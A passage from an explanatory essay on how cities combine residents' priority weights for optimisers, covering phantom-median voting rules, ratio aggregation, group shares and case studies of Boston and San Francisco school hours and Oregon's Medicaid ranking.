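In less extreme cases, the medians merely don't add up to 1. The city could divide them by their sum, but then residents could again gain by lying. Suppose three residents want weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for speed, evenness and cost. The medians are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing them by 0.8 gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). If the first resident reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead, the result is about (0.43, 0.29, 0.29), which is closer to her true weights on speed and evenness and only slightly further away on cost.

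### Adding phantom votes

Freeman and colleagues repair the median by adding artificial answers, which they call phantoms, to the real ones. For n people there are n + 1 phantoms. With two objectives, the phantoms are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so a committee of five gets phantoms at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The rule takes the median of these six phantoms and the five real answers. The table compares the results for the van service.

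| Rule | Committee, honest answers | Fifth member reports 1.00 | Six want 0.9, four want 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.656, Middle | 0.696, Fast | 0.58, Middle |
| Median | 0.62, Middle | 0.62, Middle | 0.90, Fast |
| Median with phantoms | 0.62, Middle | 0.62, Middle | 0.60, Middle |

Under the phantom rule, the fifth member gains nothing by lying, and the four dissenters have some influence. The rule is proportional, which means that when every voter puts all their weight on a single objective, each objective's weight equals the share of voters who chose it. Freeman and colleagues build on a theorem by Moulin to prove that, for two objectives, it is the only truthful and proportional rule that treats all voters alike and whose weights never jump when an answer changes slightly.

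The phantoms seem less arbitrary when compared with what would happen if people exaggerated freely. If the six all reported 1 and the four all reported 0, the mean would be 0.60, and no one could get a result they preferred by changing their answer. The phantom rule gives the same result when everyone answers honestly.

With more than two objectives, the phantoms have to move. They all start at zero and spread upwards, staying equally spaced. At each moment, the rule takes the median of the answers and phantoms for each objective separately, and it stops when these medians total 1. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three people want (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). With three people, the rule uses four phantoms. The calculation below takes the objectives to be speed, evenness and cost.

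| Phantoms | Speed | Evenness | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The group's weights are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For speed, the seven numbers in order are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the fourth is 0.4. When three people each put all their weight on a different objective, the same procedure gives each objective a weight of one third.

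People can't bring the result closer to their true weights by lying, even though their answers affect where the phantoms stop, if closeness is measured by the sum of the differences across the objectives. If the phantoms stayed still, a false answer could only push the medians away from what the person wants, by some total amount. The phantoms then move to bring the sum of the medians back to 1, which can help the person by at most the same amount. People also never do worse by answering honestly than by staying away, which matters in a voluntary consultation.

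A facilitator could explain the same rule without phantoms. Each person gets one credit for each objective and spends as much of it as they like. An objective's weight is its share of all the credits spent. In the example, the three people spend (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The totals are 2, 2 and 1, so the weights are again 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Nobody can get closer to the weights they want by spending differently.

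### What the phantom rules give up

The moving rule can change a weight that everyone agrees on. If one person wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another wants (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both wanted 0.8 on the first objective, and both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A council would find it hard to explain such a change to residents.

Changing how the outermost phantoms move can keep each weight within the range that people asked for, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between being proportional and avoiding results that everybody could improve on. Freeman and colleagues prove that only one moving-phantom rule always avoids such results, and it isn't the proportional one. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes this rule as moving its phantoms one after another, while the proportional rule moves them together. Moving them one after another minimises the total distance from people's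 answers, but it favours majorities as heavily as the median does. If 100 people put everything on speed and 99 put everything on evenness, speed gets the whole weight.

In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) constructed truthful rules for three or more alternatives that do not use moving phantoms. But they also showed that the known limits on how closely a phantom rule can approach a fair division apply to every truthful rule that treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike, and responds smoothly to the voters' answers.

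A more practical limitation is that the theory assumes people care about how close the weights are to their own, but passengers care about which plan the city runs. This makes no difference with two objectives, because moving the weight away from a person's own never leads to a plan they like better, but with three objectives it can. Suppose the three people in the phantom example must choose between two plans that each score 0.5 on speed. Plan X scores 0.8 on evenness and 0.1 on cost, and Plan Y scores 0.2 on evenness and 0.9 on cost. The first person, whose weights are (0, 0.5, 0.5), prefers Y by 0.55 to 0.45. If everyone answers honestly, the weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and X wins by 0.54 to 0.46. If she instead reports (0, 0, 1), the weights become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and Y wins by 0.525 to 0.475.

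The new weights are further from hers, but she gets the plan she wanted. A city that uses a phantom rule with several objectives should therefore not promise residents that honesty is always their best strategy. Lying is harder than with the mean, though, because she would need a good idea of the other answers and of how each plan scores.

### When the group's ratios contradict one another

Some procedures, such as the analytic hierarchy process, ask people for ratios between weights instead of the weights themselves. The median ratios can be inconsistent with one another even if each person's own ratios are consistent. Suppose three people compare the objectives a, b and c.

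| | a:b | b:c | a:c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In each person's row, the first two ratios multiply to give the third. The medians in the bottom row don't, since 2 × 1 is 2 and the median for a:c is 4. An analyst could ignore one of the medians and work out the weights from the other two, but the weights would differ greatly depending on which one was ignored.

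| Median ignored | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a:c | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b:c | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| a:b | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, look for the consistent set of ratios that disagrees least with what people reported. The result depends on how a rule measures disagreement. In their example, people compare clearing forest, burning gasoline and creating landfill trash. If the rule adds up plain differences between the numbers, one gallon of gasoline comes out as bad as 1.5 bags of trash. Measuring the forest in smaller units changes the answer to 2 bags, although nobody has changed their mind and this ratio doesn't involve forest.

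The logarithmic rule removes the problem by adding up the differences between the logarithms of the ratios, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Conitzer and colleagues prove that it is the only distance-based rule that both ignores the choice of units for every comparison and always selects the median when there are only two things to compare. The rule can be computed quickly, and Zhang's *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* presents a significantly faster method.

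The logarithmic rule does not always select a single set of weights. For persons 1, 2 and 3, all three sets in the second table tie for least disagreement, as do many sets in between. Taking the geometric mean of each ratio gives one of the tied sets, with weights of about 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. Geometric means are always consistent with one another if each person's ratios are consistent. But a single extreme answer can change a geometric mean greatly, so people can gain by exaggerating, just as they can with the ordinary mean. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether people could gain by misreporting under the logarithmic rule.

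The way officials divide up the objectives can also change a median. In the 2015 paper by Conitzer and colleagues, three voters judge how bad a unit of gasoline is compared with landfill trash. They agree that it adds one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence. The first voter thinks these effects are as bad as 2 units and 1 unit of trash respectively, the second says 1 and 2, and the third says 1 and 1. The median is 1 for each effect, so gasoline counts as 2 units of trash. If the voters had judged gasoline as a whole, they would have answered 3, 3 and 2, with a median of 3. Unlike the splitting bias in questionnaires, this discrepancy arises even if every voter reasons perfectly.

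### Letting people state preferences about the objective

All these rules combine weights for objectives that a designer has chosen. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking people about the objective itself. In a standard allocation problem, participants report how much they value what they receive, and the designer maximises the sum. Under the proposal, they also report how much they care about other goals from a list, such as equality. Shirali and colleagues work this out for people who dislike inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics:

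value to a person = own benefit − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Here α is how much the person minds having less than others, and β is how much they mind having more. The person's shortfall against anyone who has more enters the first average, and their lead over anyone who has less enters the second. The system then maximises the sum of these values instead of the sum of the benefits.

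Suppose two districts share 90 hours of van time a week. An hour produces 1 point of benefit in district A and 0.8 in district B. The standard approach gives all 90 hours to A, for a total of 90 points. Now suppose each district reports 0.1 for both α and β. A's lead of 90 points takes away 9 points from A for discomfort and 9 from B for resentment, which cuts the total value to 72. The best division under the new objective is 40 hours for A and 50 for B. Each district then has 40 points of benefit, and nothing is subtracted for inequality, so the total value is 80.

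Shirali and colleagues compare the two approaches using three measures. The loss is the fall in total benefit as the designer originally measured it, here from 90 to 80. The gain is the rise in total value as the participants measure it, here from 72 to 80. The individual trade-off is the largest factor by which anyone's own benefit shrinks, here 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, for district A.

Their main result is that the loss stays modest if people dislike inequality only mildly. With two participants, it is at most 2(α + β) ÷ (1 + α + β) of the value that the better-off participant puts on the things they value more, where β measures that participant's dislike of inequality and α measures the other's. In the van example, this limit is a third of 90, or 30 points, and the actual loss was 10. With many participants, the limit on the relative loss doesn't grow with their number. The gain can be many times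 the loss. But one person's benefit can shrink by a factor close to the number of participants, so a small overall loss can be very large for one person.

The gain can never be negative, because the new allocation maximises the participants' stated values. It shows that the system did what people asked, which is a reasonable goal, but it cannot show that their answers were accurate or that the list of goals, which the designer still draws up, was complete.

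Districts can also easily manipulate the result by misreporting their weights. If District A reported a β of zero, the combined figure would be 0.1, just below the 0.111 at which shifting hours becomes worthwhile, so A would keep all 90 hours. District B has an equally strong reason to exaggerate α. Shirali and colleagues show that payments can make honesty the best strategy if each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others, but a city could hardly charge districts for their opinions about fairness. Their work is theoretical, and they did not test the method on a real service.

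The proposal lets people state preferences that better methods of combining weights cannot recover. A parent in San Francisco could ask for a place at a popular school and also say how much weight the system should give to integration. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests why questions about individual cases do not capture such views. It considers two goods and two equally deserving recipients. Someone who cares about proportionality wants each recipient to get one good, so they have no reason to prefer either recipient when asked only about the first good. An AI system that learns weights from separate comparisons could miss this preference entirely, however many people it asks.

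### Giving groups a share of the decision

So far each person has counted equally, but a city may want to count groups instead. Suppose 800 passengers live in busy districts and want a weight of 0.8 on speed, while 200 live in remote districts and want 0.2. The table shows how the result depends on what the city counts.

| What the city counts | Weight on speed | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each passenger, by the median | 0.80 | Fast |
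| Each passenger, by the mean | 0.68 | Fast |
| Busy and remote districts as two equal groups | 0.50 | Middle |
| Busy districts as one group, remote districts as three, all equal | 0.35 | Even |

The last two rows contain the same people with the same views. An official who draws the boundaries between groups can therefore choose the plan without changing anyone's answer. The group shares are themselves weights, and the city needs a reason for them that people can debate before they know who benefits. A small change in a group's share can also change the result. Remote passengers are 20 per cent of the total, and Middle would win if their share of the decision were just over 22 per cent.

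Group weights are much less controversial when they only correct for uneven response rates. If remote passengers make up 20 per cent of all passengers but only 5 per cent of those who reply, the city can count each of their replies 4.75 times, which restores their true share without giving anybody extra influence. The correction works badly when very few people reply, since five replies representing 200 passengers could easily be untypical.

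Giving a group more than its true share of influence requires a political argument, usually that the group has more at stake. A similar argument favours people who know more, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest instead that experts explain the relevant facts and voters then decide. This uses the experts' knowledge without giving them extra votes on a question of values.

Some groups could also set their own weights. Conitzer and colleagues point out that two countries may reasonably want different trade-offs for the same pair of activities. If each district ran its own vans, it could set its own balance between cost and waiting time, but the districts would have to share one weight for evenness, because it concerns the gap between them.

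### Protecting a minority's share of the service

A proportional share of the weight doesn't guarantee a proportional share of the service. If 70 per cent of residents care only about speed and 30 per cent care only about evenness, the mean and the phantom rule both give speed a weight of 0.70. The city then runs Fast, which scores zero for evenness, so the minority gets nothing it wants even though evenness has a weight of 0.30. If the city were dividing a budget instead, 30 per cent of the money could fund something the minority wanted.

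Where the city can divide money or time, doing so protects the minority better than a larger weight does. If the city can change the schedule from day to day, it could run Fast on five days of the week and Even on the other two. Where a budget pays for separate projects, the Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the money to spend on projects they support. If the city can't divide the service, a constraint such as the 30-minute cap on the gap protects the minority more reliably than a share of the weight.

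Researchers have also tried to build protection into the aggregation rule. *Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules* (2024) presents a family of rules with a setting that can be adjusted gradually, from maximising the group's total welfare to protecting whoever is worst off. Officials can see how much total welfare is lost with each step towards protection. However, almost none of the rules fully meets the standard requirements for such methods, and the paper did not examine whether people could gain by lying. Somebody also has to choose the setting, which adds another weight for the community to debate.

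### Voting on plans instead of weights

The city could avoid combining weights by asking residents to vote on the plans. They would see each plan's average wait and gap, and would not have to express their views as numbers. They could also choose the plan with a 31-minute wait and an 18-minute gap, which is not the best plan under any set of weights. Voting also suits people who apply thresholds or exceptions.

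With the original three plans, a majority vote gives the same result as the median weight, so it protects a minority no better. With three objectives, majorities can also contradict one another, for example when one resident cares only about speed, another only about evenness and a third only about cost.

| Plan | Speed | Evenness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
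| R | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the three residents prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R. Whichever plan the city chooses, a majority would rather have another. If officials put the plans to a vote two at a time and drop the loser each time, the order of the votes determines the winner. Averaging the weights does not settle the choice either, because all three plans then tie at 0.5.

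Voting on plans also becomes impractical when there are many decisions. Residents can compare three timetables, but not the thousands that an optimiser might consider, or every choice of which passenger to collect next. One solution is to model each participant's preferences and combine the rankings the models produce, for example by a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks. Another is to put a few contrasting plans to a vote and derive weights from the winner. A range of weights will usually fit the winning plan, so the city should check that they all lead to acceptable decisions in cases the residents did not see.

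Residents should be able to ask for a plan that isn't on the shortlist. San Francisco's families could not do this with their list of schools. Residents also need reliable figures for the waits and gaps, which someone has to calculate before the vote.

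## Finding out what a set of weights will do

With three van plans, a spreadsheet is enough to work out the waits and gaps each set of weights would produce. In a larger service, an analyst runs the optimiser on past bookings with each set of weights and records which plan it picks and who waits longer. Even people who know a service well often can't predict the results from the weights.

### Why a priority and its effect come apart

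One cause is that objectives are correlated. Suppose the city adds fuel use as a third objective, and each plan's fuel score equals its speed score. Residents give speed 0.35, fuel 0.35 and evenness 0.30, so they value speed only a little more than evenness. With only those two objectives, the same ratio would make w about 0.54, and Middle would win. With fuel included, Fast wins by 0.70 to 0.67, because any weight on fuel also helps the faster plan. Residents who wanted to save fuel have unintentionally widened the gap between districts.

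Objectives can also conflict less than people expect. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a tool that found boundary plans improving the mix of family incomes, the efficiency of transport and the continuity between elementary, middle and high schools at the same time. Where such a plan exists, people may be arguing over the weights because of a trade-off they don't have to make.

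Changing a weight also cannot produce a result that no plan offers. Raising w from 0.70 to 1 does not make service faster, since Fast already has the shortest wait of the three plans. If 20 minutes is too long, the city needs another van, which is a matter for its budget. Elsewhere, a tiny change in w, such as from 0.66 to 0.67, switches the plan. With several objectives and thousands of plans, the only practical way to find these switching points is to rerun the optimiser across many combinations of weights.

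### Plans that no weight selects

Even a thorough search across the weights can miss a good plan, such as the earlier one with a 31-minute wait and an 18-minute gap. It would also miss a plan called Compromise if the city used it to replace Middle. Compromise has an average wait of 31 minutes and a gap of 33 minutes, which gives it a score of 0.45 on both objectives. Its total is therefore 0.45 for every value of w, while the better of Fast and Even always totals at least 0.5. Compromise never wins, although neither rival beats it on both objectives. Residents who tried every value of w would see only Fast and Even, and would probably conclude that no plan lay between them.

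As with the earlier plan, a limit solves the problem. A floor of 0.4 on the evenness score, which allows a gap of at most 36 minutes, rules out Fast. In the table, w stays at 0.7 and only the floor changes.

| Lowest evenness score allowed | Plans left | Winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Fast, Compromise, Even | Fast | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | Compromise, Even | Compromise | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | Even | Even | 0.30 |

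Analysts can search for plans by raising the floor in small steps and, at each step, finding the fastest plan that meets it. With two objectives and small enough steps, this method, called the epsilon-constraint method, finds every plan on the efficient frontier, including those that no weight selects.

The missing plan matters less when a service can alternate between plans. If the city ran Fast and Even on alternate days, the average wait and the average daily gap would both be 30 minutes, slightly better than Compromise on both. A school can't easily alternate between opening at 7:30 and 9:30, so a district that chooses school hours by weights alone may never see its best compromise.

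### Proposing, simulating and revising

A city can build these searches into its consultation. The analyst starts with a few contrasting sets of weights and limits, runs the optimiser on the same past bookings for each, and shows residents the resulting waits. Residents say what they find unacceptable and why. The analyst then changes a weight, a limit or the list of objectives and runs the optimiser again. The committee that revised the allocation of donor lungs in the United States had a dashboard of simulated outcomes for this purpose. Before a final vote, the analyst should also test the favoured plans on weeks of bookings not used to design them.

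The results need to be broken down by group. Suppose remote districts account for a fifth of the van service's trips, and waits are the same across all of them. The city's averages and gaps then correspond to these waits.

| Plan | All trips | Busy districts | Remote districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 min | 8 min | 68 min |
| Middle | 26 min | 21 min | 45 min |
| Even | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |

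Going from Middle to Even saves remote passengers about five minutes and makes everyone else wait about 19 minutes longer. The evenness score rises from 0.6 to 1, which makes the gain for remote passengers look larger than it is. After seeing these figures, a remote resident who had argued for a high weight on evenness might well prefer Middle, and could ask the city to score the longest wait instead of the gap.

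People rarely get the chance to find out what a set of weights will do. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on drawing school zones in San Francisco, observes that organisers usually ask for preferences before anyone has seen a feasible map, which limits people's influence on the outcome.

Asking for limits early causes a different problem, because often no map meets all the ideal constraints at once and somebody has to decide which to relax. The framework in *Optimization Meets Participation* therefore gives stakeholders interactive tools for finding constraints they could give up. It also has to allow for families' reactions, since a zone affects a school's diversity both by limiting who may apply and by changing which schools families choose. A simulation of the vans can similarly be wrong if it assumes that bookings stay the same, since shorter waits might attract new passengers,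 who would make the waits longer again.

In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) used language models to test how much the repeated exchange helps. One model played a stakeholder with fixed, hidden preferences about the hours of ten San Francisco schools. Another helped it find a schedule among 59,049 possible ones. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the pair reached the best schedule for that stakeholder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent after a single exchange. The gap remained even though the simulated stakeholder tried to give all the relevant information at the start.

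The experiment gives a reason to plan for several rounds, but it doesn't show how people would fare. Unlike a simulated principal, which has complete preferences that the program can score, a real one may discover a preference only after seeing a schedule, and has colleagues who want something else. Drossman and colleagues also found that a specialised assistant, with prompts and tools built for the problem, did better in fewer exchanges than a general chatbot, partly because the chatbot sometimes made modelling errors that nobody noticed. Such errors are worrying for a city, since residents would be judging a plan that did not match what they had asked for.

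### Whether displays help people understand

Showing people a trade-off does not guarantee that they understand it. In *Designing Interfaces to Help Stakeholders Comprehend, Navigate, and Manage Algorithmic Trade-Offs*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) built a display for algorithms that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Users could move a threshold so that the algorithm wrongly predicted reoffending less often but missed more people who would reoffend, or the reverse. They could also choose a point on a curve between fewer errors overall and a smaller difference in errors between groups. On the model for Black and white defendants, reducing that difference from 158 cases to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

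The researchers recruited 301 Americans online and analysed 286 after an attention check. They randomly assigned people to a graphic display, a text display or no display. On the two test questions about trade-offs, people without a display gave correct answers 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for the graphic display and 65.6 per cent for the text. Even with the text display, about a third of the answers were wrong. All three groups also rated their own understanding about equally highly. To find out whether a display works, a city therefore has to test residents with a question such as what happens to the longest wait when w rises, rather than ask them if they understood it.

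Participants still disagreed about which setting was best after they understood the displays. When choosing between the two kinds of error, 29.4 per cent took the middle setting, which had the fewest errors in total. On the other curve, 21.8 per cent chose the smallest difference between groups and 16.8 per cent chose the fewest errors. After using a display, 22.3 per cent trusted the algorithm more and 25.1 per cent trusted it less. One participant had noticed that the settings could produce almost any result a researcher wanted. That is a reasonable thing to learn from a display, so officials should not treat lower trust as a sign that the display has failed.

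Yu and colleagues also interviewed six researchers who had studied algorithms in criminal justice. All six quickly learned to use the display and correctly identified the trade-offs. One said that it could make the trade-offs clear but could not settle which was right. Another wanted five more definitions of fairness, while a third warned that each addition would make the tool harder to use. The online record for the published version, *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2020), also includes a related study of ten potential designers of anti-vandalism tools for Wikipedia. In that study, a similar display helped designers with little machine learning training recognise trade-offs and make choices that fitted their goals. Neither set of interviews included people subject to the decisions.

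An earlier project had less success with the same idea. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) describes the Consensus Game, in which people ranked objectives such as food prices and carbon emissions, then saw up to three policies and had to find the one that best fitted their ranking. The 53 players, mostly recruited through the project's own contacts, understood the ranking at once but struggled with the policies, because they had to compare shapes on charts. Guides helped only the patient players. Tserpes also notes that filtering policies by a ranking can throw out efficient options. Comparing policies is the harder step and the one that matters for control, so a city should expect to spend most of its meetings on it and write out what each plan would mean for a passenger.

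### Boston chooses its school hours by optimiser

In Boston, a school bus serves several schools one after another each morning, so the schools have to start at different times. These start times had hardly changed since 1990. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poorer health and lower achievement among teenagers. Disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

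The district began with a survey in autumn 2016. Parents and staff scored every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who built the optimiser, describe how they combined the scores in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019). They rescaled each person's scores so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least liked as 0, then averaged them for each school, giving each parent twice the weight of a member of staff, a ratio the district chose. To steady the results where few people replied, they added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average opinion of parents across the city. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so the imaginary parents had most influence there.

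The resulting preference score was a poor objective. Most people wanted to start between 8:00 and 8:30, and each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents at the same school also disagreed, so any time would have supporters and critics. The district instead used four goals from its public meetings: have more high school students start after 8:00, have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special education students, and spend the transport savings in classrooms. It also wanted to do this fairly. The optimiser combined the objectives in a weighted average, and the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs before the district chose a schedule.

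On 6 December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future school hours should optimise these criteria. The list of new times appeared the following night. The new schedule was a success by the district's measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The savings might reach 18 million dollars, but 84 per cent of the 125 schools would change their hours.

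The losses fell mainly on families with young children. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools, mostly elementary or combined elementary and middle schools, would open at least two hours earlier. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and one parent expected to pay thousands of dollars for extra after-school care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. One three-year-old there needed almost two hours to get ready in the morning and travelled with a nurse.

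The Mendell result follows from how the district measured its objective. A count of pupils who finish after 4:00 treats ending at 1:55 the same as ending at 3:55. More weight on that objective would not have protected the Mendell's families, because their school already met it in full. Spreading start times across the morning then lowered bus costs, and because high schools started later, the early times went to younger children. Henderson shows a related problem. Bertsimas and colleagues gave weight to a preference score for schools with many special education students, but a score averaged over many schools can improve while one of them does much worse.

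The district's analysis found no link between the changes in school hours and race or income. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, replied that parents of colour more often had low-wage jobs, with less freedom to rearrange their working hours and less money for care. Both claims could be true, because the analysis measured only how the changes were distributed, and the same change in minutes can be harder on some families than on others.

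Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. The district first paused the plan and arranged ten more public meetings, then withdrew it on 22 December. Superintendent Tommy Chang told families that the shifts had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). Bertsimas and colleagues described the decision as a delay to adjust the weights and constraints, but K-12 Dive, an education news site, later reported that the new times had never taken effect. High school students therefore did not get the later starts in the plan. Chang said the old schedule still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*.

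Drossman and colleagues attribute the failure to people's feeling that the district had excluded them. Yet the district had received more than 10,000 survey responses, and Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) cites the district's claim that it had done 18 months of outreach and held 17 meetings, though parents called the outreach underwhelming. The timing of the consultation was probably a bigger problem than the amount. Families had commented on priorities, and the committee had voted on them, before anyone could look up a particular school's new hours.

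### San Francisco lets officials explore

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco. The district's chief of operations contacted Delarue in December 2020. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Its 133 schools started at as many as 18 different times. Setting start times was a separate problem from the district's troubled system for assigning pupils to schools.

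Lian, in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Researchers can compute a schedule but don't know what it has to achieve, and the officials who do know can't compute one. In Boston, each run of the program took about 30 minutes. For San Francisco, the researchers used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, reports that the researchers aimed for schedules that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget. They narrowed the possible schedules to a few thousand and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick a box to impose a constraint and see the best schedules that remained.

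The officials thus did much of the exploring themselves. They could discover that a rule was too expensive and drop it without meeting the researchers each time. The schedule they chose by April 2021 had three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It saved nearly 5.5 million dollars a year and gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same finishing time, so their teachers could train together. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* uses a simple model of the two teams to argue that making them less dependent on each other matters most, and that a faster algorithm is useful mainly because it allows this.

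Families seem to have accepted the result, though not all to the same degree. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a release from the study's publisher, reports that a majority approved in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. *Surprise?* (2023), a shorter analysis with 6,304 responses, reports an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, with averages of 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. A majority can approve while one group is slightly dissatisfied on average, which is another reason to break down results by group before the decision as well as after it.

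San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. The state law required some change, and schools were teaching online during the pandemic, so families would face new routines anyway. San Francisco's earliest start was 7:50, compared with 7:15 at the Henderson. A comparison of only two districts can't show how much of the difference the interactive tools explain.

It is also unclear how much families took part in trying out schedules. Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, list parents and principals among those who used the tools. UVA Darden and INFORMS mainly describe policymakers and district leaders as the users. If the second description is more accurate, the San Francisco case shows that officials can learn what they want by trying out schedules, but not whether residents can.

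### Oregon reorders its list by hand

Officials who see a disturbing result can also change it directly. Oregon did this with a list of medical treatments. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents and partly fund this by covering fewer treatments. An eleven-member Health Services Commission had to rank the treatments. It drew on community meetings about values and a telephone survey in which about 1,000 residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be.

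The commission used these ratings in a formula that divided each treatment's cost by its benefit, which was the expected improvement in quality of life multiplied by the number of years it would last. Treatments with a lower cost per unit of benefit ranked higher. The first draft, in May 1990, ranked more than 1,600 condition-treatment pairs, and some of its rankings were startling. The physician David Hadorn (1991), in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, gives the figures for two adjacent treatments. Capping a tooth cost about 38 dollars and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman, cost 4,015 dollars and improved quality of life by 0.71 for 48 years. Both cost just under 120 dollars per unit of benefit, and capping a tooth ranked slightly higher.

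The arithmetic followed the formula correctly. The price of one operation would pay for capping about 105 teeth, and under the formula 105 capped teeth were worth roughly as much as one woman's life. The commissioners rejected this result. For the list they adopted in 1991, they sorted 709 treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by importance, with treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top. They ordered the treatments within each category by benefit, then moved individual treatments by hand where the order still seemed unreasonable. Legislators funded the first 587.

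### Changing the weights, the objectives or the result

A surprising result may be a mistake, so the first thing to check is the data. Some of Oregon's figures for costs and how long benefits last were crude. If the figures are right, what people object to helps show what should change.

The weights are wrong when people accept the objectives but not the trade-off between them. A van passenger who sees that w = 0.7 means a 68-minute wait in remote districts may decide that six extra minutes of gap is too much to accept for each minute cut from the average wait. Lowering w corrects this, but the new weight will also apply to every later decision, so residents should look at what it does in other cases before adopting it. Otherwise a group that dislikes one result can keep adjusting the weights until it gets the plan it wants.

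Oregon's commission could have lowered the rating for toothache until treating the tooth ranked below the operation, but people who objected to the order were not disputing how bad toothache is. They refused to let many small benefits add up to outweigh a life. Hadorn calls the feeling behind this the rule of rescue, a sense of duty to save an identifiable person when possible. The formula had no term for this duty, and the new categories supplied one. Boston's schedule also lacked an objective. Families complained about how much their school's hours would change, which none of the four goals measured. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for changes from current hours among the objectives their program could handle. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed a constraint that no school should have to move by more than an hour in a year.

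Overriding a single result is harder to defend, because it leaves the rule in place and exempts one case from it. Officials have good grounds for an override when the case has a feature that the rule's designers could not have anticipated. The override is also easier to accept if officials publish their reason and apply it to similar cases. Oregon's categories met that standard, since anyone could check where a new treatment belonged. The commissioners' moves by hand were more troubling, because a resident who had answered the survey could not tell whether a treatment's final place reflected the public's ratings or the commissioners' judgement, and each additional move reduced the ratings' influence on the list.

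In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan, saying that the survey undervalued life with a disability, and Oregon dropped the ratings entirely. That objection was serious, and it suggests that protection against discrimination should have been a constraint before the survey began. Instead of withdrawing its plan, Boston could have run the optimiser again with Wu's one-hour limit and published how many extra buses the limit required.

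## Donor lungs in the United States: from a community exercise to national weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for donated organs in the United States. When it redesigned the rules for donor lungs, the committee in charge asked people for weights in 2020, simulated ten sets of weights, and invited public comment before anything changed. In Boston, by contrast, families could not look up their schools' new hours until after the vote. The new lung weights took effect on 9 March 2023, and public documents show where most of them came from.

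### From categories to a points total

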